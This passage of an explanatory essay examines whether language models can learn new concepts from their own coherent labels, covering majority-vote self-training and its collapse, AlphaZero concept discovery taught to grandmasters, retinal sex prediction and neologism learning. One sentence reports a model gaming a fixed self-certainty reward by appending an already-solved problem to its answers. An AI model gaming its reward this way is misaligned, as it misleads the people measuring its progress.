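where β again sets how strongly training holds the model in place. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct one 35%, and various others 25%. With β = 1, three rounds raise the wrong answer to 93% and reduce the correct one to about 4%. If the same answer keeps winning the vote, its probability approaches 100%, whether it is right or wrong.

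He and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on one mathematics problem at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of 25 problems, the model's confidence grew while its preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one changed from right to wrong.

On a set of about 17,000 problems, training with majority voting at first matched training with correct answers. Later, the model's answers became more consistent with each other while its accuracy fell. Nearly all the runs, across five label-free rewards and many training settings, eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, while rewarding low entropy led to repetition.

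Self-certainty held up better than most of the other rewards. Zhao and colleagues found that training was stable as long as they computed self-certainty with the current model. When they used a fixed copy of the original model, the model being trained learned to raise its reward by adding an already solved problem to its answer. But self-certainty computed with the current model can also fail in longer runs. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports that it can keep increasing while reasoning accuracy declines.

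In experiments by He and colleagues, a model with 4 billion parameters became unstable sooner than one with 1.7 billion. Small training sets helped. Training stayed stable for 600 steps on sets of up to 128 problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more.

In one of these small experiments, He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong. Training on those answers still improved accuracy on other problems. The model can't have learned the correct mathematics from wrong answers, so the training probably strengthened general habits it already had. Randomly labeled examples seem to have helped in a similar way in Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments.

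He et al. also report a result that seems to conflict with their account. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority-vote answers to 30 competition problems. Its average accuracy rose to 68.1%, above the 50.8% the original model reached by majority vote over 1,024 attempts. They conclude that the model can now solve a broader range of problems.

But beating a majority vote doesn't require a new ability. If the original model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, the vote is wrong, yet 64 attempts almost certainly include a correct one. Practice on other problems could then make the correct answer more common than the wrong one. The difference is also only about five of the 30 problems, and the model was trained on the same problems it was tested on. A comparison with the original model's pass@1,024 would be more informative.

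### Choosing among candidate concepts

A few correct labels can pick out a concept that is already among the model's candidates, as with the features of the poems. If there are 1,000 candidates and each label rules out half of those that remain, about ten labels are enough.

Now suppose the concept isn't among the 1,000 candidates and is unrelated to all of them. Each candidate still has a 50% chance of agreeing with each label. After ten labels, about one candidate remains, as before, but it will be right on only half of new examples. After 20 labels, probably none remain, so the labels have ruled out every candidate without identifying the concept the model lacks.

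The number of additional labels the model needs depends on how much it has to learn. For example, a language it has never seen might have 500 nouns that are each masculine or feminine for no particular reason, so that knowing the genders of 499 doesn't help with the last one. Recording the genders takes 500 bits, so determining them all takes at least 500 yes-or-no labels.

The model can't supply these bits itself. It produces labels from its parameters, the inputs and random choices, and here none of these contains information about the genders. It could still produce coherent labels, for instance by marking every noun that ends in "a" as feminine because that usually works in Spanish. This may partly explain why larger training sets improved accuracy with gold labels but mostly not with the models' own labels.

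However, the inputs may contain the missing information. If the unlabeled examples were whole sentences in a language with articles like the French "le" and "la", a model could learn to sort the nouns without any labels. Qiu and colleagues cite a theorem that unlabeled data reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor in the worst case, but this factor can be large for complex data.

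### New concepts made from familiar ones

A concept can also be new to a model even when the model has learned every part of it. For example, it might never have sorted poems by whether they both mention the sun and have an even number of lines. With 1,000 basic concepts, "and" could join 499,500 pairs, and choosing one takes about 19 bits. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) describes tasks with several steps, each using a basic skill. With 1,000 skills and three steps, there are a billion possible tasks, but choosing one takes only about 30 bits.

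A few dozen labels might be enough to identify a combination of concepts, if the model considers combinations at all. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning greatly improved separate mathematical skills but often did little for problems that combined them. For instance, training a model to find greatest common divisors and roots of polynomials did not improve its accuracy on problems that needed both skills. Accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most cases.

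Practice at combining skills seems to help. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by joining two others, then tested them on problems with three parts. A 4-billion-parameter model got 69% right, compared with 40% for one trained only on the original problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training and use arrangements of operations they hadn't seen, although some arrangements remained difficult.

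These results came from training with correct answers or automatic checks. On Countdown, He and colleagues instead had the model check whether each proposed expression used the right numbers and reached the target. This worked much better than rewarding low entropy, and one model's accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%. Checking an expression takes only basic arithmetic, while finding one can require a long search. A model could therefore use a skill it has to improve one it largely lacks, although it still has to find some correct expressions by itself. This reward goes beyond coherence because arithmetic, not agreement among the model's answers, determines which expressions are right.

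### Evidence that coherence taught something new

To show that coherence alone can teach a concept, researchers would first need to know that the model lacked it. They could pretrain a small model on text that excludes the concept, then confirm that the model still can't apply it to new examples when given 20 correct labels. For problems with open answers, they would also check that the model still fails when given many attempts.

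They would then train the model on its own most coherent labels and repeat the tests. If 20 correct labels now led to 90% accuracy instead of 50%, the training would have added something that the labels alone couldn't bring out. Using a few labels in the test also avoids the problem with the sun poems, where the method had no information about what the user wanted. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor He and colleagues reported a comparison like this.

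The experiment would need two controls. One copy of the model should train on random labels, since training on even wrong answers can improve a model. Another should train on the unlabeled inputs as ordinary text. If that copy learned the concept as well as the model trained on its own labels, the information came from the text, and making the labels coherent added nothing.

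## Do models hold concepts that people lack, and can anyone ask for them?

A model might also have concepts that people lack. These are hard to study because nobody knows what to look for. Most of the evidence comes from eye photographs and chess, where researchers can score a model's answers without knowing how it reached them.

### A familiar category with unfamiliar cues

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They can't tell from the picture whether the patient is a man or a woman. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin and colleagues trained a neural network on data from 284,335 patients. It predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, which means that given one random photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, it would tell which was which 97% of the time.

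Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), tried to find out what such a network relies on. They trained one and made heat maps of the regions that most influenced its answers. They also altered photographs to make the network more confident that the eye was male or female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels and sharper edges around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

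From these images they wrote 14 hypotheses about measurable differences, tested them on 100 new photographs, and retested the nine that passed on another 400. Five passed both tests: men's retinas had longer vessels, more branches, more branching points, more vessel coverage in one quadrant, and a darker area around the optic disc. The three hypotheses about the disc's size, brightness and sharpness all failed, although a sharper disc was one of the most consistent patterns in the altered photographs.

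Before learning about these differences, 26 ophthalmologists picked the man's retina out of a pair 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of training, they were right about 66% of the time, according to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024). They had also practiced on 50 pairs with feedback, so they could have picked up cues that nobody described to them. Delavari's network, trained on far less data than Poplin's, scored 0.73 on photographs from a Vancouver hospital, which is equivalent to being right on 73% of random pairs. The doctors may have learned much of what that network could do, but they were still far below the 97% for Poplin's.

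Other researchers started from measurements that doctors already use. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) describes an earlier study that combined such measurements and predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Delavari and colleagues object that the study tested about 40 measurements on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about two would appear significant by chance even if none differed between the sexes. It's also unclear whether neural networks use the same measurements. In March 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind the prediction as elusive.

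These networks learned familiar categories, "male" and "female", using correct answers from medical records, so none required a new concept. As with the blog posts, people lacked only the cues for telling the categories apart.

### Searching AlphaZero for new chess concepts

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero without knowing in advance what they were. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations.

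Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that another player can use, and represent it as a direction in the network's activations. To find candidates, they took positions from AlphaZero's games and kept those where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. At that gap, the stronger side scores about 61% of the points. If a concept explains the stronger version's choice, AlphaZero probably learned it late in training.

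In each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Write z⁺ₜ for the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those of an inferior line. The method looks for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The concept must be at least as present in the preferred line as in the inferior one throughout. Minimizing the sum keeps most of the vector's components at zero, which removes irrelevant information. In practice, the inequality needs a minimum margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would be the best solution. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them could be arbitrary.

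*Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on the LessWrong forum, connects this work to Collin Burns's argument that unsupervised concept discovery should scale to superhuman systems. Like contrast-consistent search, the method finds a direction from pairs of activations without human labels, but it uses AlphaZero's search to determine which line of play in each pair is better.

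Most of the candidate vectors were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They collected positions where the vector's inequalities held and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on the best move in less than 20% of them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should improve the student's choices more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games does. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
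- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each vector from the main directions in the network's activations on grandmaster games, and then from those on AlphaZero's own games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived. The novelty filter compares games, though, so it could also pass an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely play.

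### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then taught 13 of the concepts to four grandmasters who have all held world championship titles. Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts. They first solved about four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

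| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Scores can change only by whole puzzles, so this mix of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts. The gain could still be statistically significant, but it is less certain than the reported error implies.

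The experiment also lacked a control in which grandmasters studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, although the student network had a comparable control. The grandmasters' improvement may therefore partly reflect a general readiness to look for counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think players who routinely look for such moves are less susceptible to this effect. They call the study a proof of concept.

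In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where Black could chase it away with a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defenses around Black's king. Several moves later, that weakness made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing after that trade.

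Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but their combination here was unfamiliar. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. After studying the concept, the grandmaster solved two of four new puzzles, having solved none before. So an expert can apparently learn to apply a concept that nobody can yet define. This is the best evidence so far that a trained system can hold such a concept, though the concept seems to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way.

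### Giving language models new words

Grandmasters can learn from examples because they are used to studying chess positions. Schut and colleagues suggest that people in other fields may need new words. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added such words to language models in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained only the new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, on examples of a concept. Using the word in a prompt could then control things like flattery, text length and whether answers were incorrect.

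They also asked the model what each new word meant. Its explanation of the word trained on incorrect answers included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To test an explanation, they put it in a prompt in place of the word and measured whether the model's behavior changed in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

Some explanations worked for reasons people would not guess. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a new word trained on single-sentence answers. The model gave "lack" as a synonym for it, and asking for "a lack answer" did make replies much shorter. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

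The word in this example has a strange effect on the model, but the concept is ordinary, since everyone knows what a short answer is. The method also needs examples of the concept, and people can't choose examples of a concept they lack. A search like the one in AlphaZero might supply them, and a new word could then stand for whatever the examples share.

### Asking for a concept without a name

Internal Coherence Maximization, by Wen and colleagues, needs people to write a task description and a consistency rule, which nobody can do for an unnamed concept. The description gives the model a question to answer, and without the rule the search could give every example the same label.

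A person could still ask the model to divide the examples into two reasonably large groups. The model would then probably return the most salient grouping. As with the sun poems, the coherence measure of Qiu and colleagues would favor an unlikely grouping only if that grouping were easier to apply.

Suppose a set of 1,000 medical reports can be divided by topic or by an unnamed concept. Identifying the topic grouping takes 5 bits and identifying the unnamed one takes 30. If the model predicts each label with probability 0.95 in both groupings, the labels take another 74 bits, so topic wins with the lower total, 79 bits against 104. If the model could predict the unnamed grouping's labels with probability 0.97, they would take only 44 bits, and that grouping would win with a total of 74, but only if the search found it. Someone would then have to work out what the two groups were, because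 the score doesn't show what a grouping means.

One could instead adapt the procedure from chess by collecting many groupings from different random starts and keeping only those that a weaker model could learn from examples and that known features such as topic, length and tone could not predict. However, every candidate in AlphaZero came from a choice between better and worse play. Without such a comparison, a grouping of medical reports could be unfamiliar and teachable without being useful.

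People can also ask for an unnamed concept indirectly, by naming something it helps predict. A doctor could ask which of two patients is more likely to have a heart attack, and the model might answer using a distinction that doctors don't make. The usual rule for comparisons would apply. Doctors could then benefit from the concept without learning what it is. But labels that match what most doctors would say would fit the prompt equally well.

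### Checking an unfamiliar grouping

If a method returns a grouping that nobody recognizes, researchers can test whether it predicts something they can observe. Suppose a model divides patients into two groups, and 8% of one group have a heart attack within five years, compared with 4% of the other. The grouping is related to heart attack risk, but it may only reflect age. Poplin's network could estimate a patient's age to within about three years from the retina alone, and older people have more heart attacks. Comparing patients of the same age would show whether age explains the difference, but researchers can only adjust for features they have thought to measure.

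Testing many groupings also produces false positives. Of 100 meaningless groupings, about five would pass a test at the 5% threshold. Delavari and colleagues therefore retested on new photographs and corrected for the number of tests, which eliminated four of the nine differences that had passed the first time. Some groupings, such as a distinction between styles of poetry, may have no outcome to predict.

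Teaching the grouping to experts tests it without requiring a known outcome. If they learn to label new examples correctly, the grouping has a pattern that people can follow. But people can also learn a useless or misleading pattern, such as one that sorts factual claims by political leaning. Schut and colleagues could treat AlphaZero's moves as correct because the program is far stronger than any grandmaster, but a language model seldom has a comparable record. Failure is also hard to interpret, since the experts may only have needed more time or better examples. Filtering for teachability favors concepts close to ones people already have, so it could remove the most foreign ones first.

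The quickest check is to ask the model to explain its labels, but the explanation may describe a familiar concept that only resembles the one the model used. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts, because the words already have meanings. For example, a model might divide 1,000 contracts by an unnamed concept and explain that one group is "vaguely worded". A lawyer who follows this explanation might agree with 900 of the labels. The other 100 could be the cases where the concept differs from vagueness, so treating them as mistakes could hide the difference.

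Researchers could check whether the 100 exceptions have something in common by training a second model to pick them out from the rest. If that model can also pick out exceptions among new contracts, the explanation is incomplete. The missing factor could still be ordinary, such as the length of the contract.

Plug-in evaluation doesn't solve this problem, because it measures whether an explanation changes a model's behavior, and "lack" passes that test without helping anyone understand the word. Asking people to label new examples using only the explanation would expose machine-only synonyms, but a good stand-in would still score 90% in the contract example.

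### Do capable models mostly share human concepts?

How often these problems arise depends on how many of a model's concepts people already have. McGrath and colleagues found evidence of a large overlap in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). They could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, even though it had never seen a human game or been rewarded for human-like play. They also used an unsupervised method to find several features that people could interpret. They conclude that researchers should expect to find human-understandable concepts in a wider range of systems than before, including new ones.

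Hewitt and colleagues argued in an earlier position paper, summarized in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, that people and machines each have concepts that the other does not easily understand, so the two need a shared vocabulary. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. Lomasov and colleagues studied a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. The researchers describe the representations in those deeper layers as alien.

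The drop could have a simpler cause. Deeper layers are closer to the choice of a move, so the network may stop representing control of the center once it has used it. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments with Alice and Bob, later layers similarly tended to reflect the answer the model was about to give. A test for human concepts can show that they have become harder to read, but not that concepts unknown to people have replaced them.

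Finding many human concepts in a model also does not limit how many others it may hold. Schut and colleagues, who include McGrath, counted the independent directions needed to describe AlphaZero's activations, as an informal proxy for the number of concepts. In one late layer, they counted 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's own games and 7,857 for grandmaster games, a difference of about 5%. In another, the difference was about 3%. Taken at face value, the counts suggest that most of what AlphaZero represents also occurs in human play, but a trivial direction counts as much as an important one.

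Language models might share more concepts with people than AlphaZero does, because they learn from human writing, but they could also pick up patterns that the writers never noticed. Schut and colleagues suggest that their method could be a framework for other systems, but they tested it only on AlphaZero. Applying it to a language model would require a replacement for the chess search, which ranks one continuation above another without asking a person.
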